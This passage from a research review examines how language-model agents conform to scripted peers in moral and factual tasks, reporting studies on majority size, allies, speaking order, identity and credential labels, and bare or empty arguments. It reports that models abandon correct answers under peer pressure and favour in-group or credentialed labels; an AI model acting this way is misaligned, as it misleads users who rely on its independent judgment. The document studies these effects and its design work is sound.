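| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| *Average of these five* | 14.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| Phi-4 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 55.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35.2% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| *Average of these two* | 25.9% | 40.2% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, held their initial ratings less firmly with each additional opponent. Wang and Koch describe the decline as almost linear, although the first opponent affected Phi-4 much less than the second or third. The average change in the probability of Phi-4's initial rating was +0.25 with three supporters, then +0.18, −0.09 and −0.36 with one, two and three opponents.

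The five stronger models mostly kept their answer against two opponents and one supporter, but gave it up in an average of 41.5 percent of trials when all three peers opposed them. The rate ranged from 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 60.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch acknowledge that they had only two weaker models and that the stronger ones tended to be newer, so the difference between the groups may not be due to strength.

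They conclude that stronger models can resist a majority but often yield to a unanimous one, much as Asch's subjects did. A simpler explanation, which gives unanimity no special role, is that the models follow the majority of the statements they see and keep their position in a tie. The final prompt also shows the agent its own first statement, and if that statement is counted, the four ratios become 4:0, 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3. The stronger models gave way only at 1:3, where their side was in the minority.

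A larger group could separate the two explanations. If the agent has one ally and four opponents, its side makes only two of the six statements, but the other agents aren't unanimous against it. An agent that needs only one ally should hold its position, while one that goes by the number of statements on each side should yield.

The stronger models left their initial rating more often when all three peers supported them (3:0) than when one supported them and two opposed them. Wang and Koch take this as a sign that having a single ally helps an agent resist the majority. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a supporter could argue for a rating one or two points away from the agent's, or for the end of the scale. An agent that moved from 5 to 6 along with its supporters would count as having abandoned its position. The 14.5 percent rate at 3:0 also includes any changes that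 would have occurred without peers, which the study could not measure because it had no control condition without them.

### What a single ally changes

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested the effect of an ally on questions with correct answers, using a text version of Asch's line task, exam questions and logic puzzles. The study covered twelve open models ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven scripted peers each gave only an answer letter (a stance-only condition), and the researchers scored only the questions that the model had answered correctly when alone.

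When all seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it in 13.3 percent of trials. When the fourth of the seven gave the correct answer instead, they adopted the wrong one in 14.1 percent, which is not a significant change. Asch's subjects, by contrast, had erred far less with an ally. (Soffer and colleagues also ran versions in which the ally and the majority carried group labels.)

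Allies affected large and small models differently. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 7.1 percent of trials without an ally, 6.0 percent with one, 4.3 percent with two and 1.3 percent with three. For the six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the rate rose from 10.4 to 13.5 percent with the first ally and fell below 10.4 percent only with the third. Soffer and colleagues conclude that smaller models abandon a wrong answer only once its supporters are outnumbered. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they adopted the wrong answer in 6.7 percent of trials without an ally and 6.0 percent with one.

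An earlier benchmark, BenchForm (Weng, Chen and Wang, January 2025), examined how majority size affects conformity on reasoning problems. On its measure, independence rose with model size, from 19.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version.

Any of three other differences between the studies might explain why an ally helped on moral questions but not on factual ones. Wang and Koch's ally was one of three peers, gave reasons, and joined an agent that could see its own earlier statement. Soffer and colleagues' ally was one of seven, gave only a letter, and joined an agent that could not see its earlier answer.

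Neither experiment separates the effect of having a peer who agrees from the effect of the other peers not being unanimous. Asch separated the two with the confederate who gave a different wrong answer from the majority's. In the promise trial, the peers could answer 2, 2 and 5 in one condition and 2, 2 and 7 in another. If the focal agent stays at 5 equally often in both, then it needs a peer who disagrees with the majority, but that peer doesn't have to agree with it.

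### More speakers or more arguments

Each peer in Wang and Koch's study gave two or three sentences of reasons, so replacing a supporter with an opponent also adds an argument against the agent's position and removes one in its favour. Conformity jumps from 7.3 to 41.5 percent between the last two ratios, and the cause may be the third opposing peer, the third opposing argument, or the loss of the only argument on the agent's side.

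The arguments also differ in quality. Each peer read the earlier speakers before writing, and in the example that Wang and Koch print, the last opponent begins by building on the previous one's point. A language model rated a sample of the peers' messages for persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 7. Messages from peers who shared the agent's initial rating averaged 3.96, while those from peers six points away averaged 2.64. So the most distant opponents probably also had the weakest arguments.

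An experimenter can separate the effect of speakers from the effect of arguments by varying each independently. Suppose there are three good arguments for answering 2 in the promise trial: a third person relies on the promise, the harm can be prevented another way, and breaking the promise would make later promises worthless. The table shows the four conditions with invented adoption rates.

| | One argument | Three different arguments |
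|---|---|---|
| **One speaker** | 20% | 35% |
| **Three speakers** | 25% | 60% |

In this example, two more speakers add 5 points if they only repeat the first one's argument, and 25 points if the group presents three arguments. Two more arguments from the same speaker add 15 points. Both conditions with three arguments can use the same text, with only the speakers' names changed, so that any difference between them must come from the number of speakers. In the conditions with one argument, each of the three arguments should appear equally often, or the result will depend on which one the experimenter picked. It also helps to write the arguments in advance so that none builds on another.

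The psychologists Harkins and Petty (1981) used this design with people in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*. Students heard one speaker or three present one argument or three. Three speakers with three different arguments persuaded the students most, ahead of both one speaker who gave all three arguments and three speakers who all gave the same one. Harkins and Petty proposed that each new speaker prompts listeners to think harder about what comes next. Consistent with this, additional speakers made weak arguments less persuasive. In experiments Harkins and Petty published in 1987, the advantage of several speakers disappeared when students believed the speakers had worked together as a committee.

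If language models behave similarly, the effects of speakers and arguments would not add up, as in the invented rates above. The extra adoptions would also be hard to classify as social pressure or argument, since they would depend on the number of speakers, but only because the agent gives more weight to the speakers' reasons.

### Who speaks first

In all these experiments, the peers answer before the focal agent gives its final answer. When agents take turns in a real discussion, the first speaker has no one to follow, while later speakers see other answers before giving their first. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared turn-taking with simultaneous answers on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used the dilemmas on which human commenters disagreed most.

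GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs. Each model chose one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was, and explained its choice. A debate ended when the two models agreed, or after four rounds. In the simultaneous version, each model gave its first verdict before seeing the other's.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
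| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

These percentages are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the pair agreed from the start. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT-4.1 in six.

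When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 no longer seemed resistant to influence. If Claude spoke first, nearly 90 percent of debates ended in the first round, because GPT-4.1 usually gave the same verdict. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40 percent ended in that round. The two models had agreed on 66 percent of dilemmas without seeing each other's answers, so it seems that GPT-4.1 moved towards Claude's verdicts and Claude moved away from GPT-4.1's.

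Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's verdict from the previous round, from the tendency to give a verdict that another speaker has already given in the current round. GPT-4.1 scored highest on both. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds that it would give that verdict again by 8.3, and each earlier speaker who had given the verdict in the current round multiplied them by 9.2. The figures were 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini, and 4.4 and 1.03 for Claude. An experimenter who had used only one of the two formats would have called GPT-4.1 either the most independent of the three models or the most compliant, depending on the format. The difference resembles Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students who had written down an answer were much harder to move.

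GPT-4.1's agreement with earlier speakers isn't necessarily conformity, because the model read their explanations as well as their verdicts. An agent that speaks second also has no earlier answer to change, so the experimenter needs a baseline from separate runs. These runs should use the same instructions as the debate, because the debate instructions alone changed Gemini's judgments. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model for verdicts three times without mentioning a debate, Gemini found the writer blameless in about 27 percent of dilemmas. In the opening round of the simultaneous debates, before it had seen any other answer, it did so in about 51 percent.

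Researchers usually control for order effects by counterbalancing, which means using each order equally often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran all six possible orders of three speakers. The results depended on more than who spoke first. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group found the writer blameless in over 70 percent of dilemmas, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

With scripted peers, the experimenter should rotate the ally's position too. In Wang and Koch's printed example, the ally speaks first and the opponents speak last, while Soffer and colleagues always placed the ally fourth of seven. Seven speakers have 5,040 possible orders, but a small selection can be enough. For four speakers A, B, C and D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each speaker in every position once and directly after every other speaker once. Counterbalancing only averages over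 order effects, so you can't tell from the average whether an agent simply follows whoever spoke last. The results for each order are therefore still worth reporting.

### When a head count is evidence

The number of peers who disagree can be good evidence if they reached their answers separately, so following a majority is not always just an effect to control for. Suppose an agent and its three peers are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. The agent says yes and all three peers say no. If all four judged independently and nothing else favours either answer, the odds in favour of "no" are (7/3)³ to 7/3, or 49 to 9, so the agent should switch to "no" with about 84 percent confidence. If two of the peers merely copied the third, the three answers count as one, the odds are even, and the agent has no reason to switch.

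Most groups fall somewhere in between. The effective number of independent voices is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of peers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, one peer's mistake says nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, they are always right or wrong together. The formula follows from the variance of an average. For *n* independent answers that each have variance σ², the average has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, the same design effect that applies to repeated runs of one question. *n*ₑ is the number of independent answers whose average would be equally precise.

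Three copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation *r* between their mistakes is 0.8, they count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15 independent voices. At a correlation of 0.5, three copies count as 1.5 voices, ten count as 1.8, and no number of copies counts as more than 1/*r*, which is 2. An agent that sensibly allowed for its peers' similarity would therefore be moved by the first few and hardly at all by the rest. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models did roughly this, though the results don't show why.

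Batra and colleagues estimated the correlation for three copies of each small model they tested, using questions that had a reference answer and on which the copies initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of reflection without contact, the three copies were worth 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, depending on the model. After twelve rounds of discussion, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07, which implies a correlation above 0.9.

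When three agents began a shorter discussion split two to one and were unanimous after three rounds, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases. Discussion improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

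These estimates need an answer key, because they measure the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. The promise question has no answer key, so an experimenter can measure how often agents agree on it, but can't tell whether they share an insight or a bias.

Scripted peers provide even less evidence than copies that chose their own answers. An agent that knew about the script should ignore their number, though not necessarily their arguments. An experimenter could test whether an agent does this by telling it in one condition that three judges answered separately, and in another that someone assigned them their positions. If the agent follows both groups equally often, it isn't treating their number as evidence.

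### Deferring to others on moral questions

Philosophers disagree about whether the word of even independent and reliable judges is a good enough reason to adopt a moral view. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she accepts a trustworthy friend's word that it is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she does not understand why, so she can't act for the reasons that make it wrong or apply them to a new case.

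In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) gives priority to the people affected by a decision. He imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, and whose friend has judged them correctly from the start. Enoch argues that the man should defer to his friend about the next war, because trusting his own judgment would expose others to a greater risk of serious wrong. Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In Defense of Moral Testimony*, observes that people often ask their friends for moral advice and that this is usually unobjectionable.

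Enoch's case depends on a track record, which the person can check against his own later judgments. Three unknown peers who answer 2 have no track record. If the experimenter gave them one, then on Enoch's view an agent that adopted their answer without hearing a reason would count as updating. On Hills's view, the agent would still lack the understanding it needs to act well.

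## Who the peers are said to be

Suppose an experimenter introduces the three peers in the promise trial as professional ethicists, and the focal agent then adopts their answer more often. The title may have influenced the agent. But if a language model wrote the peers' messages with instructions to sound like an ethicist, the arguments may also have improved. The basic control is to keep each message's wording the same and change only the stated author.

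Without this control, the author and the text change together. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran debates on five policy questions, such as basic income and the death penalty, and had a neutral GPT-4o agent pick the more persuasive side in each turn. With one debater per side, the agent picked the side in favour of the proposal in 74 percent of turns when that side ran on the larger model, and in 40 percent when it ran on the smaller one. The paper describes this as conformity to more intelligent agents. However, the larger models wrote different, and probably better, arguments, so GPT-4o may just have responded to the text.

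Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, held the text fixed and used political and social topics. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no author named and once for each of nine stated authors: a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified AI model, and each of the four models by name. Without a named author, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, with the largest drop in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

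DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 percentage points on average and by 23 points on the war in Ukraine, but it rose by 1 point on the war in Gaza. The model rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the stated author was "a person" and at 0 percent when it was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The effect of a label can therefore depend on the claim it accompanies, and an average over many topics can hide this. These models rated single statements and had no earlier answer to change, so the results show bias in judging a message but don't show whether a model would adopt its view.

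### Self, user or another AI

Wang and Koch applied the same control to 78 moral dilemmas. After measuring a model's baseline, they chose a rating other than its most probable one and presented it, without any argument, as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave the planted rating a higher probability than the rating that was most probable at baseline. The table shows how often this happened.

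| Model | The model itself | The user | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |

All eight models followed a rating more often when it was supposedly their own than when it came from another AI. The difference was 31 to 74 points in the three models where it was largest, which Wang and Koch call older, and 5 to 27 points in the other five, which they call newer. They suggest that training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, may explain the change. But the division by age is shaky, because they count Phi-4 as newer here and older in their experiment on distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2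 came out at about the same time as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The newer models could still be swayed. When Wang and Koch replaced the attribution with an instruction to consider the planted rating when answering, GPT-5.4 committed to that rating in 85 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 54 percent. When they wrote that some people found the rating reasonable, the rates were 7 and 6 percent. An experimenter who compares authors must therefore use the same sentence for each, because the difference between "asks you to consider" and "chose" may affect the answer more than the peer's name does.

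The sentence that attributed the rating to the model began "Note that your previous answer was". To find out which words mattered, Wang and Koch tested four versions, with and without each of "Note that" and "your", on 20 dilemmas and four models. The version with neither only mentioned an earlier response to the question. In the pooled results for all four models, commitment fell significantly without "your" but not without "Note that", so they concluded that "your" is responsible for the effect.

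This fits Qwen-3.7-Max well. It committed in 36 percent of trials with "your" alone, 33 percent with both expressions and 10 percent with neither. GPT-4o committed often only with both expressions, in 81 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent with "your" alone, 13 percent with "Note that" alone and 11 percent with neither. The pooled test only partly shows this, because GPT-4o contributed just 31 trials to the version with both expressions, while each of the other models contributed 120. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini showed little difference between the versions.

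An agent that follows an answer it is told it gave earlier is not conforming, since no peer is involved. But this tendency affects how to read most conformity experiments, including the promise trial, where the prompt shows the agent its own earlier 5. If the agent stays at 5, it may be sticking to whatever answer the prompt presents as its own, and it might have stuck just as firmly to a planted 3.

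Batra and colleagues measured this pull with full messages instead of bare ratings. Their prompts contained the agent's own previous response, labelled as such, and its peers' responses. In cases where a peer disagreed with the agent, they swapped the two texts, so that the peer's response appeared as the agent's own and the agent's appeared as the peer's. To separate the effect of the label from that of position, they tested each arrangement with the agent's supposed response before the others and again with it after them.

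Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds of that text's answer against its rival by 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. In logits, which measure changes in the natural logarithm of the odds, these shifts were 0.75, 1.09 and 1.30. Moving the text to the other position changed the preference by only about 0.02 to 0.03 logits, so authorship had 39 to 45 times as much effect as position. That ratio is high mostly because position had so little effect, so the odds give a better idea of the label's strength. The questions covered knowledge, values and safety.

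### Removing the names

An experimenter can also remove the authors' names altogether. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, use anonymous messages to separate an agent's response to the labels "self" and "peer" from its view of the answers. Suppose an agent has answered A and its only peer has answered B. In their model, the agent starts with some amount of belief in each answer, *α*_A and *α*_B. Reading the two responses adds *w*_self to A and *w*_peer to B. If *S* is the total after these additions, the probability that the agent now answers B minus the probability that it answers A is

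Δ = [(*α*_B − *α*_A) + (*w*_peer − *w*_self)] / *S*

The first difference concerns the answers and the second concerns the labels. Without labels, the agent has no basis for treating the two responses differently, so *w*_peer equals *w*_self and the second difference is zero. Subtracting the Δ measured without labels from the Δ measured with them leaves the effect of the labels, which Choi, Zhu and Li call the identity bias coefficient.

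They ran debates among copies of one model on exam and mathematics questions. With labels, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a Δ of 0.608 on the exam questions, meaning it switched to its peer's answer far more often than it kept its own. Without labels, Δ was 0.024. A value near zero is expected for copies of the same model, because neither copy's answer is better on average.

In most of the cases that Choi, Zhu and Li tested, the labels made the agent favour the peer, whereas both Wang and Koch and Batra and colleagues found that they made the agent favour itself. The studies used mostly different models and tasks, and Batra and colleagues also made the agent answer before it could write any reasoning of its own. None of the three studies shows which of these differences matters, so an experimenter has to check for each model and prompt whether "your answer" makes an agent more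 stubborn.

Removing every label also keeps the agent from knowing which answer it gave before. That is useful for studying the difference between self and peer, but an experiment about who the peers are should keep the agent's own answer marked and hide only the descriptions of the others. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) included a version of this test on factual questions. Agents with assigned personas read wrong answers from two peers, one similar to the agent and one different. The study then repeated the test with the persona descriptions removed and the opinions unchanged.

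A model may still guess who is speaking when a peer is anonymous, so anonymity doesn't necessarily make the peer neutral. For example, a reader who sees "Participant 3" in a study will probably think of a person.

### Blue, green, human and GPT

How much people conform depends on who is in the majority. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Dominic Abrams and his collaborators repeated Asch's line task with group labels. People gave the majority's wrong answer 32 percent of the time without labels, 58 percent when the majority was from their own group and 8 percent when it was from another.

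Soffer and colleagues ran the equivalent test with the twelve models, factual tasks and seven scripted peers from their experiments with unlabelled allies. They added one sentence about the model's own group and a label next to each peer's answer. They used three kinds of label:

- They assigned the model to Group Blue, while the peers belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. The colours had no further meaning.
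- They described the model as an AI assistant and the peers as AI assistants or human participants.
- They named the model's real family, such as Llama, and described the peers as members of that family or as GPT models.

The table shows how often the models adopted the unanimous wrong answer. Without any labels, they did so in 13.3 percent of trials.

| Label | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
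|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| *Average* | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Compared with no labels, labelling peers as members of the model's own group raised conformity by 3.5 points on average, and labelling them as members of another group lowered it by 5.6 points. But the unlabelled prompts also lack the sentence about groups, which could change the answers by itself. Comparing the two labelled columns avoids this problem because their prompts differ only in the label beside each answer. The difference between them averages 9.1 points and is statistically significant for all three kinds of label.

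The colours produced the largest difference, 12.2 points, although a colour gives no information about how reliable a peer is. When Soffer and colleagues put the models in Group Green instead, the rates changed by less than one point, so the effect does not come from a preference for the word "blue". They could not make the same check for the other labels because they wanted each model to keep its true identity. For example, the out-group in the family condition was always GPT, so the models' lower conformity could reflect something they associate with GPT as well as a distrust of outsiders.

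Human majorities were the exception, as the models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take human input seriously may keep models from applying the usual discount to humans, or that models already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human. The second explanation is simpler, and it would also mean that the comparison with unlabelled peers understates how much models discount people relative to AIs.

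Labels also changed what an ally did. When one of the seven peers gave the correct answer, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer at these average rates:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct answer from an outsider made the models more likely to choose the wrong one. When six AI assistants gave a wrong answer and one human gave the right one, for example, the models chose the wrong answer in 20.0 percent of trials, compared with 17.4 percent when all seven peers were AI assistants and wrong. Perhaps identical labels give the model little reason to consider groups, while a single exception makes the division obvious. To test this, an experimenter could have the outsider give a wrong answer different from the majority's. If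 conformity to the majority still rises, the cause must be the contrast between the labels, not the outsider's support for the correct answer.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they followed a wrong majority from their own group in 8.1 percent of trials and one from another group in 5.6 percent. Neither rate differs significantly from the 6.7 percent without labels, and Soffer and colleagues conclude that who holds the wrong consensus largely stops mattering. But their direct comparison of the two groups still shows a significant difference of 2.4 points, with the models following their own group almost one and a half times as often. Outsiders' correct answers no longer backfired, and an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to an outside majority from 5.6 to 3.9 percent.

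Reasoning may protect models less on moral questions. On a logic puzzle, it can lead the model back to an answer it has already found. On the promise question, it can produce good arguments for both sides, and the model might use reasoning to defend the answer its own group prefers. Soffer and colleagues did not test questions of value.

### Professors and track records

Unlike a colour, a title or track record seems to be evidence of the quality of an answer. Batra and colleagues varied the two independently. They showed an agent its own earlier response and one peer's response in favour of another answer, and described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public. They combined each description with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The descriptions all had the same number of tokens, and a further condition had no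 description.

The table converts their main results from logits to odds. Each figure is the factor by which changing the description multiplied the odds of the agent giving the peer's answer rather than its own earlier one.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor, record unknown | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong record, ordinary person | 1.75 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
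| From no description to professor with a poor record | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The track record mattered more than the title in all three models, and a title did not make up for a bad record. In Llama-3.1-8B, a professor with a poor record had less influence than an ordinary person with a poor record. Batra and colleagues measured how each description changed the network's internal activity and rescaled the two changes to the same size. The record still had 1.4 to 14 times as much effect as the title.

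However, the wording favored the track record over status. The record ranged from "poor" to "strong", while status ranged only from average (an ordinary person) to good (a professor). The phrase "on questions like this" also tied the record directly to the task. Comparing a professor with someone with no relevant education might have produced a larger effect for status. Because the questions again came from different domains, the averages do not show whether a track record works the same way on questions of fact and questions of value.

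Models also respond to credentials that have little to do with the question. Soffer and colleagues gave models a factual test that included matching lines and solving logic puzzles. They labelled peers as safety-audited or unaudited in one version, and as safety-aligned or unaligned in another. On average, models with no stated credential of their own adopted a wrong answer in 19.6 percent of trials when the majority had the credential and in 6.2 percent when it did not.

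The credential influenced the models more than group membership did. When Soffer and colleagues told the models that they lacked the credential, the models still followed a majority that had it more often (18.9 percent) than a majority that also lacked it (11.8 percent). The highest rate in the study, 35.8 percent, occurred when the model and the wrong majority both had the credential and the one peer with the right answer did not.

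### When identity is a good reason

On a factual question, it makes sense to give more weight to a peer who is usually right. Suppose an agent is 70 percent confident that the answer is yes, and a peer who judged independently says no. If the peer is right 90 percent of the time on such questions, the odds in favour of "no" are 3/7 × 9, or 27 to 7, and the agent should switch to "no" with about 79 percent confidence. If the peer is right only 55 percent of the time, the odds are 3/7 × 55/45, which makes the probability of "no" about 34 percent, and the agent should keep its answer. The peer's message can be worded identically in both cases. This kind of response to a peer's reliability is informational influence, and researchers who counted every effect of identity as bias would wrongly count it as a fault.

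This justifies the ordering in Batra and colleagues' results, but not necessarily the size of the effects. The agents' only evidence of a peer's track record was an unverified phrase, and anyone who can write to an agent can claim a strong record. A more careful experiment would show the agent the peer's earlier answers next to the correct ones, so that it could work out the record itself.

For the promise question, the experimenter would have to decide what counts as a correct earlier answer. If a strong record means agreeing with most people, it measures how conventional the peer is. If it means agreeing with the agent's own considered judgments, it measures how similar the two are. Enoch would still count that agreement as evidence if the agent had first disagreed and later came to accept the peer's view. If it means agreeing with professional ethicists, someone must explain why ethicists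 are the standard. People who reject all three standards may still accept that a peer can know more about the facts, such as how likely the harm is if the agent keeps its promise. A record of predicting such harms would be a good reason to trust the peer's estimate, but it would not settle how much harm justifies breaking a promise.

Some identities also change the moral question. If the peer who favours breaking the promise is the person it was made to, the agent learns that this person may be willing to waive it, which it would not learn from a stranger who said the same thing. In an experiment on social pressure, the labels should therefore not describe anyone with a stake in the decision.

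Arbitrary labels avoid these difficulties. A colour is no evidence of reliability and gives nobody a stake, so an agent has no good reason to treat the same message differently depending on the sender's colour. In the promise trial, the experimenter could assign the focal agent to Group Blue, give it the same three messages in favour of 2 in every run, and label the peers blue in half the runs and green in the rest. A second set of runs would put the agent in Group Green. If the agent adopts 2 in 40 percent of runs when the peers share its colour and in 25 percent when they don't, the 15-point difference is due to identity, not to the quality of the arguments. This difference excludes any social pressure that three peers exert whatever their colour, because that pressure is present in both conditions and cancels out.

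## Bare answers, empty text and bad arguments

Because changing a peer's label keeps the text of its message the same, it can't show which part of the text influences the focal agent. To find that out, an experimenter keeps the sender the same and varies parts of the message.

Suppose the agent in the promise trial moves from 5 to 2 after reading a peer's argument. The reasons may have persuaded it, but the message also contained the peer's answer, expressed confidence in it and filled a good part of the prompt. Any of these might have been enough to change the agent's answer.

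### From no message to a full argument

The table lists seven conditions, from no message to a complete one. A rating of 2 means breaking the promise is mostly unacceptable.

| Condition | What the focal agent reads |
|---|---|
| No peer | A request to reconsider |
| Bare answer | "My answer is 2." |
| Assertion | "My answer is 2. This is the correct answer." |
| Filler | "My answer is 2," then several sentences about the meeting's schedule |
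| Generic reasoning | "My answer is 2. I weighed every option, and this one fits the question best." (and so on) |
| Bad argument | "My answer is 2. People who break one promise soon break them all, and then nobody can trust anyone." |
| Full message | Whatever a peer wrote in an actual discussion |

The bare answer is the stance-only condition. Filler and generic reasoning are both content-free messages, because neither gives a reason that bears on the promise.

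The usual measure of conformity is the difference between the no-peer and bare-answer conditions. This difference also includes any tendency to repeat a digit that appears in the prompt. To check for this, the experimenter can mention 2 in the no-peer prompt without attributing it to anyone. An assertion then adds confidence and a few words to the bare answer. The extra length hardly matters, but the peer now endorses its answer twice.

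A filler message should be compared with the bare answer, because the two differ only in length. The extra text could move the agent toward or away from the peer's answer by making the peer look thorough or broken. It also puts more distance between the agent's earlier answer and its next one. The filler message must include the peer's answer. Otherwise, comparing it with an argument will also measure the effect of learning that answer.

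Generic reasoning of the same length adds the look of an argument. Such text is hard to write without repeatedly praising the answer, so part of its effect may come from repeated assertion. A bad argument adds claims about the question itself. It usually also uses the question's vocabulary, mentions specific facts and criticises the other answers, and an agent might respond to these signs of relevance without following the argument.

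The full message can differ from the bad argument in length, style and quality at once. An experimenter needs a way to rate quality before attributing a difference in the messages' effects to it.

An agent that adopts 2 after reading filler or generic reasoning has capitulated, since nobody gave it a reason. A switch after a bad argument is harder to classify. The agent did receive a reason, so it may have misjudged that reason rather than yielded to pressure. The remedy would also differ, because hiding the peers' answers would do little for an agent that can't spot a bad argument.

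### Choices and empty reasons in people

Psychologists faced the same problem in explaining why people often take more extreme positions after a group discussion. The members might be reacting to where the others stand or to the arguments they hear. In *What a Person Thinks upon Learning He Has Chosen Differently from Others*, Burnstein and Vinokur (1975) told some subjects what others had chosen. These subjects changed their own choices if they then wrote arguments about the same problem, but not if they wrote about a different one. Subjects who wrote arguments without knowing the others' choices did not shift either. Learning the choices seems to have had an effect because it led people to think of reasons for them. Isenberg concluded in a later review, *Group Polarization* (1986), that both choices and arguments matter, and that arguments usually matter more.

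A bare answer may not keep arguments out of the experiment, because an agent that reasons before it answers can read "2", work out why someone might say so, and find its own explanation convincing. Running the bare-answer condition with and without having the agent write out its reasoning first would give some idea of how often this happens.

In the best-known test of empty reasons, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask people at a university photocopier for permission to go first. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed without hearing a reason, and 94 percent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93 percent, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. Langer and colleagues called such empty reasons "placebic".

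Popular accounts often omit the effect's limits. When the experimenter had more to copy than the other person, 24 percent of people agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42 percent of those who heard about the rush. The famous comparison also had only about 15 people per condition. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reported four follow-up studies. In one, 82 people at copying machines were less willing to give way when the experimenter's reason was something the experimenter could control, so they must have paid some attention to its content. If agents are similar, testing content-free messages only on trivial questions will overestimate the messages' effect.

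### Five hundred wrong answers

Hao and colleagues tested four of the conditions on factual exam questions. The focal agent's prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer. A single peer proposed a wrong answer, and the agent answered again. The peer either gave only the wrong answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic reasoning, or added a plausible but wrong argument.

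One of the generic texts recommends an option because it "fits the overall context of the question", which could apply to any option of any question. GPT-5.4 wrote the wrong arguments, which are much more specific. In one, it attributes a patient's sinus infection to an immune disorder, on the grounds that the illness has also affected her ears and tonsils.

The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

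| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
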